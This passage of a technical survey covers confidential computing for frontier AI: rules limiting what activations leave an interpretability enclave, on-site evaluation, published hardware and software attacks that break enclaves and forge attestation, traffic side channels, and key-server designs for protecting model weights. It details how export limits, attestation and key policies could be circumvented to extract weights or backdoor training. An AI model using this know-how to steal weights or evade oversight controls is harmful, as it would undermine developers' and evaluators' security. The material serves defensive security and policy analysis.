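| Ordinary vLLM, graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the added delay comes from turning off the graphs, and the hooks account for only a few percentage points. But even without encryption, the server with vLLM-Lens took 3.5 times as long as the ordinary one, and with encryption nearly five times as long. The delay is acceptable for a researcher testing a few thousand prompts, but a company could hardly run such hooks on all its customer traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping graphs on for every layer that has no hook, though nobody had built this at the time.

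The timings do not measure how much of a model a determined evaluator could reconstruct from the permitted exports. In its proposal, Pour Demain describes confidential computing as ready for production and the instrumentation layer as a design that still needs to be built and tested. A demonstration on GLM-5.1 cannot settle how well the design protects secret weights, since anyone can download that model's weights. The H200s also send data between GPUs unencrypted, so a developer with a secret model would probably want newer hardware.

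Researchers can already study the internals of open models through remote interfaces, without enclaves. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States hosts large models for researchers who lack the GPUs to run them. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, and the service runs it and returns the requested values. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European service that runs on a GPU cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers tried it in a pilot study.

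These services can return raw activations because the weights don't need to be secret. They are therefore a test of whether researchers can work productively through a remote interface, but not of whether an export rule can protect a secret model. Their operators could also read the experiments, which matters to an evaluator whose test is confidential but little to an academic who plans to publish.

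Researchers could combine the two arrangements by developing a probe or steering method on an open model, where they can experiment freely, and then running the finished program on a closed model in an enclave. This would work better for applying known methods than for discovering unexpected behavior, because a closed model may behave in ways that no open model does.

### Rules for what may leave

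An instrumentation interface needs a rule for exports. Each of the main candidates would prevent some research.

| Rule | What may leave | Research it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | Averages, test results, short explanations | Inspecting a single activation to find out why a result is odd |
| Size limits | Anything, up to a fixed total | Training explanation models outside the enclave on stored activations |
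| Noise | Blurred activations or scores | Tracing small effects, and studying behaviour that appears only a few times |
| Human review | Whatever a reviewer approves | Trying many ideas quickly, and using tests that the developer must not see |

Summaries release little information if a fixed program writes them. In the natural language autoencoder study, explanations had at most 150 tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is 2,550 bits, about a fiftieth of the size of the activation each one describes. But if the researcher supplies the program, a "summary" can contain anything that fits, including a row of the model's weights.

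An AI model inside the enclave could write the summary instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material too sensitive to share directly. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open language model in an enclave to repeatedly check a lab's internal practices for an outside auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents a similar AI auditor that inspects hidden material.

The recipient of such a summary cannot easily check it. *Agentic Witnessing* reports a case in which a second AI tool re-examined a software project and found that the original assessment had wrongly listed build scripts and benchmark folders as missing. The error was easy to correct because someone could look at the files. An evaluator who received only a sentence about a secret model's activations could not inspect the activations. The rule therefore suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether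 a known probe fires on a set of prompts, more than open-ended investigation.

Limiting the total size of exports gives the firmest protection against theft of the whole model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.1 is 744 gigabytes. If no more than 1 gigabyte leaves the enclave in total, an attacker can get at most about 0.13% of that by any method that relies on exports. The same gigabyte could hold 500 million probe scores, enough for most tests.

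The limit protects individual parts of the model less well. One gigabyte is enough for the input-output pairs that reveal three 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrices, so the interface should not expose both the input and the output of the same linear step. The limit barely protects small secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may consider even the size of the weights sensitive, and the length of a single activation reveals the model's width. An evaluator could also request 8,192 different probe scores on the same token and reconstruct the full activation from them. The limit therefore has to count all exports together, across every evaluator who might share results.

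Noise alone is a poor defence because an attacker can average it away over an endless supply of ordinary text. Researchers studying rare behaviour have too few examples to do this. A model might show signs of recognising a test in only five transcripts, for instance. Noise works better combined with a size limit. The 819,200 noisy pairs needed for 10% accuracy would take up 27 gigabytes, far more than a 1-gigabyte limit would allow.

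Human review can catch things that a formula would miss, such as an experiment with no plausible scientific purpose, but it is slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's safety institute in which each side could approve or refuse every computation. At that trial's pace, reviewing 100 variations of an experiment would take 45 hours of meetings between the two organisations.

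A reviewer cannot tell by looking at 8,192 numbers whether they encode a finding or a row of weights. If the reviewer works for the developer, the developer learns what the evaluator suspects and can hold back an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. A neutral reviewer would be better, but would need the trust of both sides and enough expertise to judge the request.

Routine tests could reasonably combine a fixed interface, scores computed inside the enclave, a strict limit on total exports, and human review only for requests that exceed the limit. Evaluators could then run the probes and steering tests that Apollo Research asks for, but they could not train a new explanation model outside the enclave or browse the activations for anything unusual.

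### Bringing the researcher to the model

On-site access avoids the export problem because researchers can see everything but take out very little. Evaluators visit the developer's offices or work there temporarily as staff, use the developer's machines and leave with notes. They can look at thousands of activations and write new code after every result, but they can't memorise even one list of 8,192 numbers. This also fits Apollo Research's request for equal access, since evaluators would use the same tools as the internal teams.

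In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as screened staff, escorts, document review rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on-site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. Another reason it gives for on-site evaluation, unrelated to activations, is that outsiders usually cannot see the live internal systems in which a developer's safeguards operate, so they struggle to judge whether those safeguards are adequate.

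People working on site can still steal secrets. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with taking trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another. On-site evaluators also lose much of their privacy, because a developer that owns the computers can record every probe and prompt. An evaluator who worries that developers will train models to pass a particular test has to accept that risk or use a different test next time.

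An enclave on the developer's premises would keep part of that privacy. It could attest which model the visitors are studying, so they could check it against the version customers use, and it could keep their prepared test sets encrypted. Visitors could view raw activations in a supervised room, while the size limit would apply to any file they took home. But the developer could watch them type any new experiment on its computer.

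Staff time is the other constraint. Charnock and colleagues warn that hosting outsiders takes time from employees who may also be preparing a release, and propose a dedicated liaison to reduce the load. Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year of whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, but the law does not require access to activations. A developer might be able to host a few visitors for a month, but it could not easily host every university group that wants to study its model. For most of these groups, the realistic alternative is a remote interface with tight limits or an open model.

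## Attacks on enclaves and what they expose in each use

A limit on exported activations works only while the enclave that enforces it is intact. Attackers can break an enclave's hardware isolation or steal the keys that sign its attestation reports. Even without attacking the enclave, they can learn from what is visible outside it, such as the size and timing of encrypted messages.

### Attacks on memory

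Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory cannot read it directly, but can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, calls this a major cause of several recent attacks and concludes that fixing it requires new hardware. Intel's older SGX enclaves on consumer computers avoided the problem by varying the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

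The 2024 BadRAM attack used a memory module that reported a false size to the processor. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reported that the attack got past AMD's SEV-SNP with equipment costing about $10. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated the flaw as medium severity. An attacker would need physical access, control of updates to the start-up firmware, or top-level control of a machine with a non-compliant memory module. KU Leuven, whose team worked on the attack, says that AMD and Intel have since fixed the flaw in software.

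The same team's Battering RAM (2025) bypassed those fixes with a device costing less than 50 euros that the attacker must install on the server's motherboard. Intel acknowledged that attackers could use the device to read and change memory inside SGX enclaves and to target attestation keys. AMD responded to a report from members of the team in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, saying it planned no fix because the attack fell outside its threat model.

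WireTap, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in September 2025, only observed memory traffic. The researchers extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses enclaves. They then used a forged attestation report to join a blockchain's test network and receive its secret seed.

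Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A month later, the WireTap group extended its attack to DDR5, which current servers use, and called the new version TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated a cost of $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. The attack would fit into a routine maintenance visit, since it takes three minutes according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 according to the Ritual employee's post.

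TEE.fail obtained an attestation key from Intel machines with every security update installed. Chuang and colleagues could then sign reports for programs that had no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the host. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix. Intel (2025) also still considers such physical attacks out of scope. Intel has indicated that a software update to the processor cannot change its memory encryption, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

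### What the attacks mean for GPUs

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. The checks passed while the work ran on an unprotected machine. The attack did not extract or need any key from an NVIDIA GPU. They did this with two applications built on Phala's dstack, software for running programs inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. One hosts research notebooks and the other is a chat interface for a language model.

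The trick works because a customer normally relies on the software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to it. Once attackers can forge the virtual machine's report, they can replace that software and supply any GPU report they like. Checking the GPU's report as well therefore adds little protection after the processor's key has leaked. Gu and colleagues, who studied GPU confidential mode, similarly conclude that breaking into the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU and controls the GPU's settings.

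In their own experiments on an H100, they looked for weaknesses in the connection between the two. Confidential mode hid almost all of the GPU's control registers from the host. Of about 4.2 million reads, 1,042 returned a value, and NVIDIA does not document what most registers do. The mode encrypted the content of the driver's commands to the GPU's controller but left most of the bookkeeping around them readable, so an attacker could follow the commands' progress and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which reveals roughly how much data is moving.

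None of this exposed prompts or weights. But Gu and colleagues could not examine how CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on GPUs, protects the data and commands it sends, which include most of the secrets. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining bookkeeping data and hiding differences in timing.

### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks do not need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They assumed an attacker who controls the host and can change its firmware, for instance through the server's remote-management controller. A cloud operator has this access to its own machines.

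AMD's design gives each firmware version its own signing key, so that a chip running old, flawed firmware cannot pass as an updated one. But all of these keys derive from the root secret, so anyone who has it can forge a report for any version. Installing an update therefore does not make the chip trustworthy again, and requiring a minimum firmware version, as the WhatsApp app does, does not protect against these forgeries.

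AMD acknowledged the flaw that let Shen and Qin run their own code on the chip's security processor, asked them to keep it confidential until May 12, 2026, and published a notice. To prevent the theft of the secret itself, Shen and Qin mostly suggest changes to the chip's permanent start-up code or circuits, which would help future chips more than existing ones. For now, a key server can refuse reports from Milan processors.

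Software can also attack an enclave by observing it from outside. Researchers found that a malicious host can infer data inside a confidential virtual machine from its use of shared parts of the processor, such as caches. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), says programs can prevent this by following Intel's coding guidance. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* calls similar leaks out of scope and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

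That advice is easier to follow for matrix multiplication, which normally reads the same addresses whatever numbers the matrices contain, than for tokenization. A tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens, looks up pieces of the user's text in a table, so its memory accesses depend on what the user wrote. The model is also at risk. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

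A host can also attack through data that the measurement leaves out. Shen and Qin describe earlier work in which a malicious host used configuration tables that it supplied at start-up to insert code into a confidential virtual machine's kernel. The code ran inside the enclave without changing the attestation report.

### Leaks around a working enclave

Even a perfect enclave has to send its answers over a network, and chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each token but not its length. If each word is one token, "You may have diabetes" is sent as four encrypted pieces, whose lengths are 3, 3, 4 and 8 letters plus a constant. Many other sentences have the same pattern, but over several hundred tokens, the lengths and the pauses between them can reveal the subject.

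In 2025, Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack called Whisper Leak, in which they trained classifiers to recognise a sensitive topic from the encrypted traffic of 28 models. For many of the models, every conversation the classifier flagged was on the topic, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one, although the classifier missed most of the relevant ones. An internet provider could carry out this attack without access to the service's machines. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding filler of random length to streamed answers. In the researchers' tests, adding filler, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A service could hide far more by sending the whole answer at once, padded to a standard size, but users would have to wait for it.

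Gloria Z notes that the timing and volume of traffic can also identify users if an observer knows when a person sent a request and can match it to activity on a machine. This would weaken the anonymity a relay provides, because the relay hides the sender's address but not when the request was sent.

Shared prompt caches can reveal users' prompts through response times. A server that has stored its intermediate results for one prompt responds sooner to another with the same opening. With a shared cache, an attacker can send a guess at somebody else's prompt and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly. This works best for prompts with few possible variations, such as a standard form with one name filled in. The service can give each user a separate cache, or turn off caching between requests as Meta does.

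During training, the machines exchange gradients of a fixed size at every step. If each machine sends 82 gigabytes per step, an observer who guesses two bytes per weight can calculate that the model has 41 billion weights. Some developers keep this number secret. Padding this much traffic would be expensive, so developers who train on rented machines may have to accept that the provider knows roughly how large the model is.

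### What a broken enclave gives away

The same break does different damage depending on what the enclave holds and for how long.

| Use | Secrets inside | Typical exposure | What a break exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Weights, current conversations | Weights for months, prompts for seconds or minutes | The model, and conversations until someone discovers the break |
| Training | Dataset, unfinished weights, checkpoints | Weeks | The dataset and a model that nobody else has |
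| Fine-tuning | One party's records, another's base model, the adapter | Hours or days, repeated for new versions | Both parties' secrets |
| Interpretability research | Weights, activations, the researcher's tests | The length of the project | The model, and what the researcher was looking for |

An attack on an inference enclave exposes the conversations that follow it, but earlier ones stay safe if the service uses a new key for each session and stores nothing. A server that handles 128 conversations at a time, each lasting 30 seconds, processes about 15,000 an hour, so an attacker who stays unnoticed for a day could collect around 370,000. The attack also exposes all the weights immediately, because the server needs all of them to answer any request.

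The attacks on memory chips read the processor's memory, not the GPU's, where most of the arithmetic happens. They can still expose the weights, because the virtual machine holds the key that decrypts the model file, and an attacker who copies the key can decrypt the file elsewhere.

Training gives attackers more opportunities. A three-week run on 100 machines amounts to 2,100 machine-days, and compromising one machine may be enough to steal all the weights, since each machine holds a full copy in data-parallel training. The dataset is easier to protect, because the key server can give each machine a key only to the records it processes. If every machine instead receives the key to the whole dataset, an attacker who steals it from one machine can read every record. Attackers who can change memory might also alter the gradients, which would leave the finished model damaged or backdoored in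 every later use.

In fine-tuning, whoever hosts the machine is best placed to attack it. A bank that hosts the enclave has physical access to the hardware holding the AI company's base model, and an AI company that hosts it has the same access to the hardware holding the bank's fraud reports. Hosting the machine with a neutral third party gives both some protection, although they then depend on that party. NVIDIA's arrangement for running a secret model on a customer's own machines has no neutral party, and since the attacks of 2025, defeating it takes only about $1,000 and some skill.

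A research enclave may also store activations for later use. Recorded inputs and outputs can reveal the weights, so these recordings are nearly as sensitive as the model, and deleting the weights at the end of a project would not remove the risk while the recordings remain. An attacker who reads the enclave's memory directly bypasses a one-gigabyte limit on exports, because only the enclave's program enforces that limit.

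#### Forged attestation

An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't have to touch the victim's machine. If a key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy a suitable machine, extract its signing key in private, and request the secrets with a forged report that contains the approved measurement. The key server would then release the keys to a model's weights, a hospital's records, or both the model and the data in a fine-tuning job. A research program's export rules would also fail, because the attacker can run a version without them. In consumer inference, a phone would send its prompt to the fake enclave, and the public log of approved software wouldn't reveal the attack, because the forged measurement matches an entry in it.

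Forgery can also produce false evidence even when nobody steals any secrets. A company could sign a certificate falsely stating that it had added the noise for differential privacy, or that a model had passed a safety audit. People might rely on the certificate for years.

The Ritual employee's post points out that running the same computation with several operators makes the result easier to trust, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer, but each additional operator is another place from which a secret can leak. Safety audits repeated on several vendors' hardware face this tradeoff. Apple's two-vendor attestation avoids part of it because it adds evidence without adding another enclave.

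### The dispute over physical access

Chip vendors and many of their customers mean different things by an untrusted operator. Vendors designed server enclaves for data centres where the operator keeps intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator at all. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to resist some physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

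TEE.fail also undermines the argument Trask and colleagues make about secret evaluations, that an operator would have to collude with the chip manufacturer. Chuang and colleagues obtained a working Intel key without Intel's help, and an operator has everything else the attack needs, including control of the operating system and unlimited time with the machine.

Defenders of current practice reply that most operators won't do this. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to install a device there, and an operator who did so would involve several employees, any of whom might talk. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says that confidential computing is for making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On this view, an enclave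 makes it harder for a company to betray its customers, whom it would lose if anyone found out.

That is a reasonable basis for private chat or for a developer renting machines from a large cloud company. It fits less well where a government can give orders to the operator. US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. One speculation in the post is that a government could combine an operator's control of the machine with signing keys from the chip vendor, since neither would be enough alone. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and the vendors may not keep such keys. However, TEE.fail and the work of Shen and Qin suggest that an operator might not need the vendor.

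Developers of the most dangerous models have the weakest case for accepting the risk of physical attacks. The RAND report on securing weights calls for enclaves that resist such attacks at its two highest security levels, and Intel's and AMD's own statements show that their current server processors do not meet this requirement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, including states, as an open problem.

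#### Checking where a chip is

An attestation report proves that a chip is genuine but doesn't show who has it. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the Ritual employee's post, running it on an Intel server in a basement produces a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and Amazon do sign a statement that the machine is theirs, but their customers have to trust more of the provider's own software or hardware.

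Under Intel's published Platform Ownership Endorsement standard, an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, which cancels old endorsements and any reports forged under them. According to the post, Intel had not yet released the tools for the standard, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Proof of Cloud, a separate project, sends people to verify that particular machines are under a provider's control, which is hard to do for thousands of processors.

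Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which a key server accepts only a list of specific chips known to be in secure buildings. A key stolen from a processor not on the list would be useless. This suits training well, because the developer knows which machines it has rented. It is harder for a consumer service that adds machines daily, because someone has to keep the list accurate.

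Companies that already restrict who may run their machines regard the attacks as less urgent. Flashbots, which develops the BuilderNet system that Chuang and colleagues attacked, replied that the researchers had tested a laboratory copy and that the production system's threat model had not changed. According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had such restrictions or introduced them, instead of accepting any machine with a valid report.

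#### Limiting what one break can reach

Location checks do not stop an attack by the owner of an approved building, so operators also try to reduce what an attacker gets from a single machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server for particularly risky models offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A forged request at any other time would fail, and logging every decryption would make an unexpected one easier to spot. Long training runs would benefit less, because when a machine fails at night, its replacement needs keys immediately.

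If a service changes its keys every hour, a key stolen today does not decrypt tomorrow's conversations. But new keys do not protect model weights or medical histories that someone has already copied, and a hospital cannot replace its patients' histories the way it replaces a stolen key.

Preventing anyone from linking a user to a machine limits attacks on particular people. Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 machines and a relay spreads requests among them at random. Each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine. The chance that at least one does rises to about 10% after 100 requests and 63% after 1,000, so a heavy user's requests will probably reach it eventually. The attacker would still see only a small part of what the user wrote, and would have to recognise the user from the text. Random routing doesn't protect the weights, which are the same on every machine, and does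 little to protect training data, because an operator who wants a hospital's records knows which machines are processing them.

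## Keeping weights secret from one use to the next

Hiding the weights on one machine achieves little if another machine holds them unencrypted. Engineers copy a model's weights many times over its life, and an inference enclave usually protects only the last copy.

### Where plain copies appear

A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. The training program saves checkpoints so that it can recover from failures. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours writes 360 of them, and the last few are nearly as capable as the finished model. Storage software may also back them up to a second building, where the copies can survive after someone deletes the originals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the secrecy that an inference enclave provides.

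The fine-tuning team then copies the model to its own machines. If the team changes all the weights, or merges an adapter into them, each result is another complete model. Evaluators may need several of these, including versions without safety training, which a thief could misuse most easily. Interpretability researchers load the weights on a research cluster, often with software that lets them read any value. Finally, engineers compress the model for serving and encrypt that copy for the inference enclave.

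RAND (2024) points out that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy, however good the rest of the security is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of four places (the checkpoints, the backups, the tuning machines and the research cluster) and a 0.1% chance of stealing them from the inference enclave. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 18.6% a year. A perfect inference enclave would lower it to 18.5%, whereas cutting the other four risks to 1% each would lower it to about 4%.

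RAND therefore treats storing the weights in only a few places as a precondition for most other protection. At RAND's second security level, the company searches its network for stray copies. At the third, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and no employee can make another copy at will.

### What RAND asks at levels 4 and 5

RAND defines its five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. The highest three differ as follows.

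| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Criminal groups and insiders | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Location of the weights | A few central places | Machines physically separate from other systems | An isolated network, or a special tamper-proof device |
| Limit on output | For programs that run arbitrary code, for example 1% of the weights' size per year | For all connections, enforced in hardware, for example 5% per year | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
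| Confidential computing | Not required | Required when available | Built into the special device |

RAND's conditions for SL4 include physical protection, a key that never leaves the enclave, and enclave code that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. Programs for training, fine-tuning or interpretability research cannot meet the last condition.

At SL5, RAND expects training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a network with no outside connection. Several people must approve anything that leaves that network. Services would run on a new kind of hardware security module. These tamper-resistant devices normally store keys and use them without releasing them, but RAND's version would hold the weights and allow only inference and a limited form of fine-tuning. Staff would load the weights into the module on the isolated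 network, and no other storage device holding the weights could leave.

RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only four bits per weight. At that size, a usable copy of a trillion-weight model would take up 500 gigabytes, and a thief could move it out in ten months without exceeding the 50-gigabyte monthly allowance. The main safeguard is therefore the people who review each transfer.

RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

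### Standards and commitments since 2024

Companies rarely publish how close they are to these levels. In *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4.

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into a standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the AI companies. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their design puts all work that needs the weights, including training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research, on isolated groups of machines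 inside a network with no outside connection. They call these groups "Weight Enclaves", but each is a guarded network of many machines, not a hardware enclave. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to make stealing the weights impractical even if every other defence fails, but they have not yet set the limit.

They also want the chips inside to have enclave features that current GPUs lack. Under the draft, the GPU would block the host from accessing its memory, verify its own code without relying on the processor's enclave, and detect tampering. These features have to be designed into a chip before it is manufactured, so developers would need to ask vendors for them years ahead.

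Commitments by individual companies are weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's own plans are more modest. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, known as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to fund and complete "moonshot" security projects against the best-resourced attackers.

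Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy tied each capability level to required safety and security measures. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true of pausing development, but it is a weaker reason for delaying better security, which protects a company's own weights whatever its rivals do. The stronger reason is cost, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

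### From training to the inference enclave

If a developer wants to keep the weights even from its own staff, Pattern Labs and Anthropic see two ways to do it.

One option is to train on ordinary but heavily protected machines, encrypt the finished model for the inference enclave and immediately destroy the plain copies. This needs no new hardware and avoids confidential mode, which slows training by 10 to 20% or more. However, the weights remain exposed for the whole run, and nobody can prove that no plain copy remains. Developers can make destruction more reliable by encrypting every checkpoint and backup from the start under one key. Destroying that key makes all of them unreadable, including any that the staff have forgotten. A copy that someone made from the machines' memory would still be readable.

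The other way is to train inside enclaves and hand the weights directly to the inference enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design open, but the training enclave could take the key server's role in key release. It would check the inference enclave's attestation against a list in its own program, encrypt the weights so that only that enclave could decrypt them, and then shut down.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a similar rule into hardware. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip and a small processor that checks and encrypts everything leaving the chip. The processor could encrypt weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them, and the case would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might have to compromise on security.

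In either version, the difficulty is the list of approved recipients. If developers fix it when training starts, it may be out of date three months later because security patches will have changed the inference program. If they let someone update it, that person can approve a program that exports the weights. Requiring several people or an outside auditor to approve each update reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

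### Where the key server sits

The question of who can change the list also applies to the key server once the weights are in storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put that server.

| Location | Who can override its rules | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | The cloud provider, and anyone who takes over an administrator's account | Few, since the service often supports enclaves already |
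| A server that the model owner runs | The owner's administrators, and anyone who breaks into the server | The owner has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside an enclave | Whoever can approve a new version of its program, and anyone who can break the enclave | The key can be lost when the enclave stops |

The cloud service is the most convenient and the easiest to override. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then edits the key's policy to add their own account. The attacker doesn't have to break any encryption or tamper with the enclave. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy.

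Moving the key server to the owner's machine shuts out the provider and makes a stolen cloud account much less useful. The owner's administrators can still edit the policy, though, so an attacker who gets into one of their accounts can too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the protection when they conclude that the move eliminates this risk.

An enclave can remove administrators from the decision if its program has no command for changing the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 conditions as effectively requiring this. It is awkward in practice because many virtual-machine enclaves have no permanent private storage. Engineers can keep one running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut could then destroy the key. They could run several enclaves that check one another and share the key, but each extra one gives attackers another target.

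### One key rule or three

A developer might put its serving, fine-tuning and research programs on the same key server list, since all three are its own and all have passed review. But whoever controls a serving machine chooses which approved program to start, and could start the research program there instead. The key server would then release the weights to it, so the least restrictive program on the list determines how well the weights are protected.

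Suppose the company with the one-terabyte model has 1,000 machines for serving, 50 for fine-tuning and four for research. The research program records activations and lets up to one gigabyte leave each machine. If the same rule covers all these machines, an attacker who controls the serving machines could run the research program on all 1,000 and export 1,000 gigabytes, as much as the model. The weights can be calculated from recorded inputs and outputs, so the attacker might recover a large part of the model without breaking any enclave.

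Separate keys allow the company to set stricter conditions for research:

| Program | What it may send out | Where its key works | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Answers to users | The 1,000 serving machines | Always |
| Fine-tuning | Adapters, encrypted for the serving program | The 50 tuning machines | During an approved job |
| Research | Scores and recordings, up to one gigabyte per machine | Four listed machines in a guarded room | After two people approve a session |

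The attacker on the serving machines now gets no key for the research program. Even someone who controlled all four research machines could export only four gigabytes, or 0.4% of the model's size. This limit holds only if the key server keeps the running total, because an operator could otherwise reset it by restarting the program.

Each use also needs its own encrypted copy of the weights, with its own data key. If all three uses shared a data key, someone who extracted it from a research machine could decrypt the copy in serving storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key.

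Separate keys let the company control where, when and how often the flexible research program runs, but they do not make the program safer. It still decrypts the whole model, so a flaw in it exposes all the weights on those four machines. If a model is too dangerous to risk even there, researchers could study a smaller or older one instead. The list of machines matters as much as the list of programs, because it blocks reports forged with a key stolen from any other chip.

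#### Retired programs

Old versions of the serving program create the same problem as flexible programs. Suppose engineers find a flaw in version 7 and replace it with version 8. If the key server still accepts version 7, an attacker can run it on a machine they control, obtain the key with a genuine attestation report, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and consider it potentially devastating.

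Three programs with weekly releases would add 312 versions to the list in two years, and an attacker would need only one flawed version. Developers should therefore remove each version as soon as its replacement works. Separate keys make this easier, because withdrawing a faulty research program does not interrupt the service to customers.

Removing a version prevents only future key releases. If an attacker may already have used the flaw to get the data key, the company has to encrypt the weights again under a new key and delete the old files. This does not help if the attacker has already copied the old files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that thieves may keep encrypted weights for years, hoping that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

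### The case for one platform

Separate systems also have drawbacks. Three programs and three key rules give auditors more to read and administrators more chances to make mistakes. RAND makes reducing the amount of exposed code the main theme of SL3, and a small security team may be able to protect one system well but not three. Vendors make a commercial version of this argument. NVIDIA, for example, promises protection for any model without code changes. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future*, which summarises its responses to US and UK consultations on AI security, argues that hardware-enforced trust should become a foundation for AI systems generally.

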